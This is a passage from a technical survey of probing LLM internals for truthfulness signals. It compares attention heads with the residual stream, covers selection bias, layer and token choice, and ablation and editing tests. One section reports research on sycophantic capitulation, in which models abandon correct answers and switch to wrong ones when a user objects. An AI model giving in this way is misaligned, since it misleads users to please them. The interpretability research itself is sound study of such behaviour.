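Even learning the two class averages becomes harder as dimensions are added. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, analysed this for problems such as classifying tumours from thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients. Their classifier is a mean-difference probe that also rescales each dimension by its variance. The estimated averages are slightly wrong in every dimension, and these errors accumulate. In the simplest case, with independent dimensions and two equally common classes, their formula gives an accuracy of about

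$$\Phi\left(\frac{D/2}{\sqrt{1 + 4p/(nD^2)}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the true averages in standard deviations, $p$ the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of training examples. For a distance of two standard deviations, as in the single head above, the results are:

| Training examples | Accuracy with 128 dimensions | Accuracy with 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78% | 59% |
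| 1,000 | 83% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 84% |

A probe would need about 310 examples to reach 80% in 128 dimensions and almost 10,000 in 4,096. Li and colleagues had roughly 4,700 training answers, close to the number in the third row, where the smaller vector scores seven points higher.

This calculation favors heads because it assumes that the large vector contains no more signal than the single head does. In a real model, other heads and layers add signal, which could easily make up for the noise from the extra dimensions. Real dimensions are also correlated, so the noise has fewer independent parts than the formula assumes.

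The usual remedy for accumulated noise is to discard uninformative dimensions before training. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulated two classes with 100 examples each and 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 carried information. Two features separated the classes well, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the signal. Choosing one head similarly cuts the probe's input from 4,096 numbers to 128, which helps only if the signal is concentrated in that head.

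### A signal that averaging hides

Attention weights give a direct example of dilution. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each generated token attends to the token just before it. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to say what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. It said a falcon, but the right answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 normally gave the preceding token a lot of attention, but gave it much less when the model wrote "falcon". Most other heads in the layer gave little attention to the preceding token throughout.

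They then compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. In each layer, they selected the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. The selected head showed a clear difference between correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all heads largely hid it. For example, if one head's attention weight drops by 0.3 and the other 31 stay the same, the average drops by less than 0.01.

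The selection rule doesn't use the correctness labels, so this difference can't come from picking the head that happened to fit those labels best. The practical gain was modest, though. Vazhentsev and colleagues added head selection to an existing method for detecting unreliable answers and scored it by how well it ranked answers for rejection, on a scale where 0 is random and higher is better. The average score over twelve datasets rose from 0.101 to 0.144. Scores improved on nine datasets and fell on three, including a negligible drop on TruthfulQA (−0.020 to −0.025). Their full method scored 0.413, but it also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens.

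A plain average is also a limited test of mixing, because it gives every head the same weight, while a trained probe can give most heads a weight near zero. The result shows that a signal can be concentrated in a few heads, but not that a probe on the attention output would miss it.

### Readings that are not linear

A linear probe can't compute the length, or norm, of a head's output, because length depends on the squares of the output's components. Suppose a head produces (2, 0) or (−2, 0) for true answers and (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for false ones. Length separates them perfectly, but a linear probe fails because the false vectors lie between the true ones. This may partly explain why Ho and colleagues did well with head norms. It can't explain why a linear probe would do better on a head than on a mixed vector, since the probe can't compute length from either.

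If the output projection is invertible, a more flexible probe could recover the length of one head's output from the mixed vector. The squared length is a weighted sum of squares and pairwise products of the numbers in the mixed vector. But a mixed vector of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million such terms, compared with 8,256 for the 128 numbers of a single head. Unless researchers know in advance which terms matter, the probe would need an enormous amount of data to find the right combination.

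The toy transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues shows how a model could come to store truth as the length of a vector. Each training text has four tokens, which are a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Either both attributes are correct or both are random, so the model can predict the second one better if it can detect whether the first was correct. At the first attribute, the model combines a contribution from the subject with one from the attribute. These partly cancel only when the subject and attribute belong together, so false pairs leave a longer vector.

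Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe on this model's output at the attribute can separate true from false pairs. With normalisation, one can. A two-dimensional example, much simpler than their model, shows why. Let every text contribute 1 to the first number, and let false texts also contribute 2 or −2 to the second:

| Text | Before normalisation | After dividing by the length |
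|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False, first kind | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| False, second kind | (1, −2) | (0.45, −0.89) |

Before normalisation, the true vector lies halfway between the two false ones, so no straight line can separate true from false. After normalisation, a cut-off of 0.7 on the first number separates them.

This exposes a gap in the argument about queries. A linear probe on the normalised layer input can match any linear probe on a query, but a linear probe on the raw residual stream can't necessarily do so. Probes on queries or values could therefore beat a linear probe on the raw stream even with unlimited data. A one-layer toy model can't show how often this happens in large models, where later layers may already have turned differences in vector length into differences in direction.

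### Heads that make different mistakes

Combining several heads can beat the best of them if their errors differ. Suppose the scores of $K$ heads each separate the classes by $d$ standard deviations, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of $r$. The average of the scores then separates the classes by

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,r}}$$

standard deviations. Take 32 heads that separate the classes by one standard deviation each, which makes each of them 69% accurate. With independent noise, their average is 99.8% accurate. With a correlation of 0.7, it is only 72% accurate, and adding more heads would hardly help. The outputs of probes in the same layer were about this strongly correlated in the study by Guo and colleagues.

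Averaging the scores of linear probes on separate heads in one layer gives another linear score on the concatenated head outputs. If the output projection is invertible, a linear probe on the attention output can give the same score, so averaging reveals nothing that the attention output lacks. Averaging helps because 32 small probes are easier to train than one large one.

Combining heads from several layers draws on vectors that may no longer be recoverable from any single fused vector. Ho and colleagues combine them by majority vote, which also isn't linear. In Mistral, their voting heads fell into six groups of 16 to 79 heads, each with a different pattern of error, and accuracy stopped improving at about 240 heads. But the residual stream can be combined across layers too, and when Guo and colleagues did this, it scored about the same as the heads or slightly better.

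### The luck of the best head

The best head might win only because there are so many heads to choose from. If a head guesses at random on $N$ balanced test items, its accuracy has a standard deviation of $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points. The best of 1,024 independent guessers is expected to score about 3.25 standard deviations above 50%, and the best of 32 only about 2.07. With 200 items, the standard deviation is 3.5 points, so the best of 1,024 heads would score about 61% even if none of them contained any signal.

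| Test items | Best of 1,024 guessing heads | Best of 32 guessing layers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 61% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 53% |
| 5,000 | 52% | 51% |

The 83.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for their best head is too high to be luck. If every head's probe were guessing, the best would be expected to score about 55% on the nearly 1,200 validation answers, roughly what a probe would get by calling every answer false. Many of the answers belong to the same questions, so they aren't fully independent, but even if they were worth only 200 independent answers, the best guesser would be expected to reach just 61%.

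Picking the best of many candidates distorts close comparisons more. Suppose every head and every layer of the residual stream has a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test items, the best of 1,024 heads would score about 89%, and the best of 32 layers about 86%. Heads would seem to lead by three points even though they are no more accurate. Correlated errors would lower both figures, since heads or layers that make the same mistakes don't count as separate attempts.

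Researchers can guard against this bias by scoring the chosen head on fresh items. They can also use a max-statistic test, in which they shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search many times, recording the best score each time. The best head found with the real labels should score higher than nearly all of these shuffled-label scores.

### A corrected scan for capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, applied the max-statistic test to every head in eight models. Their label is capitulation rather than truth, the same kind of sycophancy that Genadi and colleagues studied. They asked the models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and read the vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied. They then used a mean-difference probe to predict whether the model would switch to a wrong answer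 or stay with the correct one. To keep the probe from learning which questions were hard, they used only questions that had produced both outcomes and tested each question with a probe trained on the others.

The table shows the AUROC of the best residual-stream layer and of the best head. The "chance limit" is the score that the best head exceeded in 5% of 200 scans with shuffled labels.

| Model | Heads scanned | Residual stream | Best head | Chance limit | Heads above limit |
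|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 0.632 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

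The best head beats the residual stream in seven of the eight models. Aamir and Bin Adil write that it does so in all eight, but in their tables the residual stream scores higher for Llama 3.2 3B. They attribute the lead to selection, and the chance limits make this plausible. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the best head leads by 0.062 but is only 0.019 above what shuffled labels can produce. The limits are high partly because the samples are small, with 17 to 84 usable questions per model.

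The test shows that the best heads in four models are probably better than chance, but not whether they are better than the residual stream. That comparison would require the same correction for both, and the threshold for the residual stream doesn't account for the choice among layers. Qwen2.5 7B has the most heads above the limit, and its residual stream is also the strongest. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that heads don't reveal a signal that is hidden in the residual stream. Qwen2.5 3B appears to be an exception, but its three heads above the limit are scattered over layers 2, 29 and 35, and the best one exceeds the limit by only 0.006.

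Only Qwen2.5 3B passes under the rules Aamir and Bin Adil had fixed in advance. Those rules also required each head to score more than two standard deviations above its own average with shuffled labels. For the best head in Qwen2.5 7B, this threshold was 0.924, higher than the limit for the best of all 784 heads. Individual heads' shuffled scores had too many extreme values for a standard deviation to describe them well, so Aamir and Bin Adil advise others to drop this rule.

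They also found a warning sign in Qwen2.5 7B, where 57.1% of first-layer heads beat their own thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the network. The outputs of these first-layer heads reflect only one round of mixing between token embeddings, so they can hardly contain the model's decision about whether to give in. They more likely reflect the wording of the objection, which differed between the texts being compared.

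The scan did not reproduce the strong head-level signal that Genadi and colleagues report for sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil say that their data can't settle the disagreement, because the two studies use different texts and read different positions. Genadi and colleagues' contrasting dialogues also include the model's second answer, by which point the model has already given in or held firm. This may matter a great deal, because recognising that is much easier than predicting it. The residual stream's signal was almost perfect in their study too, so neither study is good evidence that heads are easier to read than the stream.

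### A lead that survived correction

Heads do keep a clear advantage in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), which is about demographic groups rather than truth. Robbani tested whether Mistral 7B's internal arrangement of groups matches how they answer surveys. He measured how differently 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, had answered questions from the Pew Research Center. He then gave the model short descriptions of the groups and measured the distances between the resulting vectors. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, which is 1 if they have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

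He applied the same selection procedure to 1,024 heads, 33 readings of the residual stream and 1,024 random projections of the stream to 128 numbers. The scores come from data that was not used to choose the location.

| Pair of attributes | Head | Residual stream | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
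| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The lead for education and income is too small to mean much, but the other five leads are considerable. The random projections are the most informative control. They match the head outputs in number and size, so neither the number of candidates nor their size can explain why heads do better. Unlike a head output, each projection mixes everything in the stream. Robbani therefore suggests that a few components carry the relevant structure and that adding everything else dilutes it.

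The best head also beat the best residual-stream reading for all six pairs in Qwen3 8B, but he did not correct both sides of that comparison for selection.

How far this carries over to truth probes depends on how they read the vector. Robbani compares whole vectors by the angle between them, so every dimension affects the result, including those unrelated to the groups. A trained probe can learn to ignore such dimensions, so with enough examples, dilution should affect it much less.

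## In which layers and at which tokens is the signal clearest?

A probe's score depends on the layer, the token and the kind of vector it reads. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probes on the residual stream usually do best around the middle of the network or somewhat later, but probes on many neighbouring layers do almost as well. The choice of token can matter much more than the choice of layer.

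### Probing layer by layer

To find the best layer, researchers pick a token, save the residual stream there after every layer, and train a separate probe on each layer's vectors. They then plot the test scores against depth. In a model with $L$ layers, the peak and its relative depth are

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell}\, \text{AUROC}(\ell), \qquad \text{relative depth} = \frac{\ell^*}{L}$$

We can use relative depth to compare models with different numbers of layers, but only roughly, because layers at the same relative depth may do different things in different models.

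Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran this kind of study on three instruction-tuned models. The models were quantised to fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, with each weight stored in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half of them true. Three were drawn from TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA (questions with a passage that contains the answer), and FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes), and the fourth was a synthetic set of simple facts such as capitals. Aiersilan gave the models answers or claims from the datasets and applied the probe at the last token.

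The table gives the best linear probe's AUROC, its layer (or block) and its relative depth.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B (32 blocks) | Mistral 7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914, block 13 (41%) | 0.904, block 16 (50%) | 0.915, block 19 (68%) |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998, block 15 (47%) | 0.998, block 18 (56%) | 0.997, block 19 (68%) |
| FEVER | 0.955, block 17 (53%) | 0.960, block 14 (44%) | 0.921, block 20 (71%) |
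| Synthetic | 1.000, block 32 (100%) | 0.998, block 18 (56%) | 1.000, block 17 (61%) |

AUROC follows much the same curve everywhere, rising through the early layers, staying high for a long stretch and dipping slightly near the output. For Llama on HaluEval-QA, a non-linear probe stays at about 0.998 from block 12 to block 24. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model (about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

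The exact peak layers don't mean much because each test split has only 80 items. With so few, an AUROC of 0.91 has a sampling error of about 0.03, which can easily change which of several neighbouring layers scores highest. Aiersilan also appears to have picked the best block using the same test items that gave the reported score, which would inflate the scores slightly.

This also explains why Aiersilan gives a wide range for Qwen, from block 19 to block 25 (68% to 89% of the model's depth). On HaluEval-QA, the non-linear probe scored 0.998 at block 25, while the linear probe scored 0.997 at block 19. On the synthetic set, so many late blocks score close to 1.000 that the location of the peak is arbitrary. That set may also contain repeats, because it has 200 true and 200 false items but draws on only 78 facts, with one true and one false item for each. A probe can easily get a perfect score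 if the same statement appears in both the training and test data.

HaluEval-QA may be easy for a different reason. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first block, averaged over all heads. On HaluEval-QA, this measure separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.941 in Llama, but it did much worse on the other datasets. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first block works directly on token embeddings, so it can match words much more easily than it can judge a fact. Some of the 0.998 may come from similar cues.

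### The full stop in The Geometry of Truth

In an earlier study, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark located the signal by testing which vectors affect the model's verdict. They wrote statements so simple that nobody would dispute whether they were true. Some followed the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", and others translated a Spanish word or compared two numbers. They added negated versions and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or". They also borrowed messier statements from earlier work.

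They also had to check that a probe wasn't only separating likely text from unlikely text. Negated statements help because the false ones are often more probable than the true ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country. Another control set consisted of passages without factual statements, each ending in either a likely or an unlikely token.

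They searched for the signal with a method called activation patching:

1. Write a prompt with two statements labelled true or false, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada."
2. Replace "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the last statement true. Run the model on this version and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
3. Run the model on the Chicago version, but replace the vector at one token and layer with the saved one from the Toronto version.
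4. Measure $\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE})$ for the model's next word, and repeat for every token and layer.

In Llama 2 13B, only three small groups of vectors had a large effect. The vectors over the city's name probably represent the city. Those at the end of the prompt already contain the model's answer, since decoding them directly gives words such as "true". Marks and Tegmark infer that the third group, over the statement's last word and the full stop after it, represents whether the whole statement is true.

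They read their probes at the full stop because the vectors at the last word sometimes varied mainly with the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for instance, formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Llama 2 70B, however, summarised statements about cities at the full stop but not statements about Spanish translations.

For Llama 2 13B, Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of 40 (38% depth), the latest layer in the group at the full stop. This layer isn't the peak of a probing curve. Patching a vector stops having an effect once attention has copied the relevant information to later tokens, even if a probe could still read the signal there. Other layers from the early middle to the late middle gave similar pictures.

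The direction that separates true from false also changes with depth. In early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction for plain city statements is roughly opposite to the direction for negated ones. The two directions then rotate until they are at right angles, and in later layers they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, which goes with truth in plain statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France". An early-layer probe trained only on plain statements could therefore have a very high AUROC on them and still get the negated ones backwards, which the curve for one dataset would not show.

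### The tokens of the exact answer

When a model writes its own answer, the relevant fact may take up only one or two words of a long reply. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024; ICLR 2025), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found that probes do best at those words. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing it would change whether the reply is correct. The probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, and the study excluded cases where the model refused to answer.

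They had four Mistral and Llama models answer questions from ten datasets, with no limit on the length of the reply. A language model located the exact answer in each reply. They used validation data to choose the layer for each token position, so that no position had an unfair advantage. The table shows AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA (general knowledge), Winobias (working out who a pronoun refers to) and a set of maths problems.

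| Token | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| One before the end of the reply | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| End of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

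The exact answer beats the best of the other three positions by 0.02 to 0.18. The smallest gain, for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, hardly matters, but both gains on maths are large. The token just after the exact answer does about as well as the exact answer.

Orgad and colleagues plotted the signal at every layer and token. It was strong right after the prompt, faded as the reply went on, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again towards the end, though not as high. It was usually clearest in the middle to later layers. Only the last token can draw on the whole text, but it isn't necessarily the best place to read the signal in a long reply. If a reply names a capital and then calls the city iconic, the model may by the end be representing the later remark more than the claim about the capital.

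Part of the advantage could come from probing tokens that play the same role in every reply. The exact answer always contains the claim being graded, whereas the last token of a free-form reply might end a short answer or a long digression. But a probe at the exact answer can also detect which word the model chose, and some words may be wrong more often than others. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by probing at the full stop.

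### Before and after the answer

Detectors often read the last token of the prompt, as Guo and colleagues' averaged detector does, because they can then give a warning before the model has written anything. But if the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the prompt's vectors are identical both times, so a probe there can at best estimate how likely the model is to be right.

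*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compares the signal at the end of the prompt with the signal at the last token of the answer. The study is mainly about Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English common in everyday typing. Singh created the Hinglish text by replacing some of the content words in Hindi questions and passages with English ones. Three models answered 5,674 questions in Hindi, English or Hinglish, each from a supplied passage. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC at the end of the prompt, followed by the AUROC at the end of the answer, each at its best layer.

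| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.769, 0.811 | 0.755, 0.894 | 0.771, 0.837 |
| Hindi | 0.956, 0.973 | 0.947, 0.990 | 0.968, 0.983 |
| Hinglish | 0.932, 0.949 | 0.893, 0.977 | 0.962, 0.981 |

The signal is clearer at the end of the answer in all nine comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.139. But most of it is already present before the model answers, perhaps because some questions are harder than others.

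The English results are the most trustworthy. In Hindi, only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 answers counted as correct, so the AUROC of 0.990 depends on very few examples. Singh graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct reply in the wrong language would probably be marked incorrect. A probe at the end of the answer might then detect the reply's language instead of its accuracy.

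Singh's prompts asked for short answers, so the last token was probably close to the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues got less consistent results with long replies. In Mistral on TriviaQA, for example, the end of the question scored 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the end of the reply.

### One signal from the question, another from the answer

A probe's good score at the answer token doesn't show where the signal came from. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the signal can come from information that flows from the question to the answer, or from the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues tested this with 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions.

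In their example, the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, and the model answers that it is Columbia, "a hub for government, culture, and education". The key question tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina". Information from these tokens can reach "Columbia" only through attention, so Luo and colleagues cut that connection. For a probe on layer $k$, they set

$$A_{ts}^h = 0$$

for every head $h$ in layers 1 to $k$, whenever $s$ is a key question token and $t$ is a later token. If this attention knockout changes the probe's verdict, they call the item question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored.

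The probe's probabilities changed a lot for question-anchored items and barely at all for the others. Some of this difference comes from how Luo and colleagues sorted the items, which was by whether the verdict changed. But blocking random question tokens had much less effect, so the result can't be due only to the general disruption from blocking attention.

Token patching tests the same idea by changing the question. Luo and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced the subject with the subject of another question, and kept the answer. If "South Carolina" became "Ohio", "Columbia" would be wrong, and the prediction of a probe that relies on the match between question and answer should change. Predictions changed far more often for question-anchored items. Replacing random tokens had less effect in both groups. The two tests aren't fully independent, though,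 because a prediction close to the probe's cut-off flips easily under almost any change.

Luo and colleagues then removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions changed substantially for question-anchored items but stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored ones. An answer can be checked without the question if it repeats enough of the question's content, as the reply about Columbia does by mentioning the South Carolina State House. But if the answer were just "Columbia", the text would not show whether it was correct, so a probe that works without the question would have to use something else, such as how familiar the name is.

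This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that answer-anchored items tend to involve less popular people and places, and that the models answer them less accurately. They conclude that the signal comes mainly through the question when a model has learned the fact, and from patterns in the model's own answer when it hasn't.

Luo and colleagues found the same split at three token positions and in both attention and feed-forward outputs, so it isn't specific to one kind of vector. They also made use of the split by training a separate probe for each type of item and weighting the two probes with a classifier that predicts the type from the model's vectors. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions.

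### The peaks side by side

The table gives the best layers as relative depths. For Aiersilan, the figures are for linear probes on the three natural-language datasets. For Singh, the first figure is for probes trained on English and the second is for probes trained on Hindi.

| Study | Model | Token | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama 3.1 8B | End of supplied text | 13–17 of 32 | 41–53% |
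| Aiersilan | Mistral 7B | End of supplied text | 14–18 of 32 | 44–56% |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5 7B | End of supplied text | 19–20 of 28 | 68–71% |
| Singh | Llama 3.1 8B | End of model's answer | 19, 15 of 32 | 59%, 47% |
| Singh | Llama 3.1 8B | End of prompt | 12, 14 of 32 | 38%, 44% |
| Singh | Mistral 7B | End of model's answer | 15, 19 of 32 | 47%, 59% |
| Singh | Mistral 7B | End of prompt | 14, 2 of 32 | 44%, 6% |
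| Singh | Qwen2.5 7B | End of model's answer | 27, 16 of 28 | 96%, 57% |
| Singh | Qwen2.5 7B | End of prompt | 15, 14 of 28 | 54%, 50% |
| Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 13B | Full stop | 15 of 40 (from patching) | 38% |

Most of the figures fall between about 40% and 60% of the model's depth. Li and colleagues' best single head is in layer 14 of 32, or 44%. The signal usually peaks later in Qwen than in the other two models. This holds on all three of Aiersilan's natural-language datasets and in three of Singh's four comparisons, though Singh's difference is large only for English-trained probes at the end of the answer.

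In all six comparisons in Singh's data, the best layer at the end of the prompt is earlier than the best layer at the end of the answer, by one to 17 layers. The largest gap is probably noise, because it depends on Mistral's peak at layer 2 in Hindi, where there were only 17 correct answers. Even so, the best layer may depend on the token.

### How a fixed layer or token can mislead

A study that compares kinds of vector at only one layer may find a winner that would lose elsewhere. These invented AUROCs show how:

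| Vector | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Attention leads feed-forward by 0.06 at layer 16 and trails it by 0.05 at layer 22. When each is read at its own best layer, they are nearly level, at 0.90 and 0.91. Vicidomini's results partly match this pattern, since feed-forward outputs trail in the early and middle layers and then catch up. Vicidomini's main table compares both at the residual stream's best layer, which may not be the best layer for either.

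Vectors with the same layer number come from different stages of the computation. A query in layer 15 is computed from the residual stream after layer 14, while the residual stream after layer 15 also includes that layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. This difference hardly matters on the plateau, but where the curve is steep, the later vector may score higher only because it includes another layer's outputs.

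Fixing the token can have a similar effect. Suppose the signal is strong at "Hartford" but the probe is applied to "city", several words later. The value vector at "city" may contain little of the signal, but a head that attends to "Hartford" can copy the signal into its output at "city", so head outputs would score higher there. At "Hartford" itself, the values might score as high or higher.

This affects how to interpret the comparison by Torop and colleagues, who used the last token throughout. In one of their TruthfulQA formats, the last token ends a full answer, while in the other it is a single letter, which is the exact answer. The ranking of queries, values and head outputs could differ between the two formats.

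The choice of token can also matter more than the kind of vector. Orgad and colleagues found that moving from the end of the reply to the exact answer raised the AUROC by as much as 0.18, whereas Guo and colleagues found gaps of about 0.02 or less between heads and the residual stream. A fair comparison would therefore try every layer and several tokens for each kind of vector, choose the best combination on validation data, and score that combination on new texts.

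## Does the model use the signal where it reads best?

A probe only reads the model's internal vectors, so it can find a signal that later layers don't use. The layer, token or head where the probe scores best may therefore have no influence on what the model writes. To test for influence, researchers have to change the vector there and see whether the output changes.

### How a readable signal can go unused

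Suppose two numbers in a vector are both 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but the later layers use only the first to produce the answer "True" or "False". A probe on the second number would classify every statement correctly, yet setting that number to zero would not change any of the model's answers.

Ablation, the most direct test for use, removes part of a vector. To remove a direction $w$ of length one, researchers subtract the vector's component along it:

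$$x \rightarrow x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

Patching replaces a vector with one saved from a different run, as Marks and Tegmark did with Chicago and Toronto. Steering adds a vector the researcher chooses.

Ablation, patching and steering can all give misleading results. Ablation has no effect if the model has a second copy of the signal elsewhere, and it can also damage the model in ways unrelated to truth. A patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including things the researcher didn't mean to test. Steering can produce vectors that no ordinary text would, so when it changes the output, it shows that the location can affect the output, but not that it normally does.

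Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to compare what a probe reads with what the model uses. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then split its residual stream into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each aligns with a truth probe and then by how strongly it affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

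Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The shared features had an advantage because they were chosen partly for their effect on the output. The probe-only result is more informative, because removing those features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones but changed fewer answers.

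*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Minerva 7B. Removing a truth probe's direction restored none of 25 suppressed true answers, while removing the direction for the false word restored 11.

### Retesting the heads that probes choose

Inference-Time Intervention steers the heads whose probes perform best, and its success seemed to show that a few heads contain the model's representation of truth. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strongly this kind of success supports that conclusion by editing 16 of the 1,024 heads in the same model, Alpaca 7B.

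They first applied the original method to 16 heads drawn at random, computing the usual shift for each head from its average outputs for true and false answers and trying a range of strengths. They did this for 16 separate draws. Shifting the heads chosen by probes gave a far higher product of truthfulness and informativeness ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and shifting the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

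But the original method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the shifts. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, its probe scores poorly, and the average difference used as its shift is mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because they received bad shifts. A fair test has to give every set of heads the best possible edit for those heads.

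Wang and Veitch find that edit by training it. From 60% of the TruthfulQA questions, they made 6,560 pairs, each with a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$. With $\pi_0$ for the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ for the edited model's, training minimises

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

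This objective, called IPO, makes the truthful answer more likely relative to the untruthful one, up to a target set by $\tau$. The experiments used values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1 the target is 5, which means multiplying the odds in favour of the truthful answer by $e^5$, or about 150. At 0.5 the factor is only 2.7. IPO also penalises overshooting the target, which discourages unnecessarily large changes.

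The edit itself is simple. Let $a_t$ be all the head outputs in a layer, joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Training learns a vector $r$ of the same size for the layer and a vector $b^h$ of 128 numbers for each chosen head, and the edit is

$$a_t^h \rightarrow a_t^h + (r \cdot a_t)\, b^h$$

The edit's direction is fixed, as in Inference-Time Intervention, but its strength $r \cdot a_t$ changes from token to token. The edit is equivalent to a small change to the output projection, so Wang and Veitch could train it with LoRA, a standard method for fine-tuning with little compute.

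As a benchmark, training this edit on all the heads at once produced answers that were almost always both truthful and informative. Edits at the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well. Edits at 16 random heads also did about as well in many cases, even though the same heads had looked useless under the original method.

Editing a single head was sometimes enough too. Wang and Veitch trained an edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and five of the edits matched the benchmark. None of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, but with only 24 tested, the number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430.

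A trained edit to a head can work even if that head never carries a truth signal in normal use, partly because anything added to the head's output passes through the output projection into the residual stream, where every later layer can use it. If so, a successful edit is very weak evidence that truth is located in the edited heads, and Wang and Veitch conclude that it is little or no evidence.

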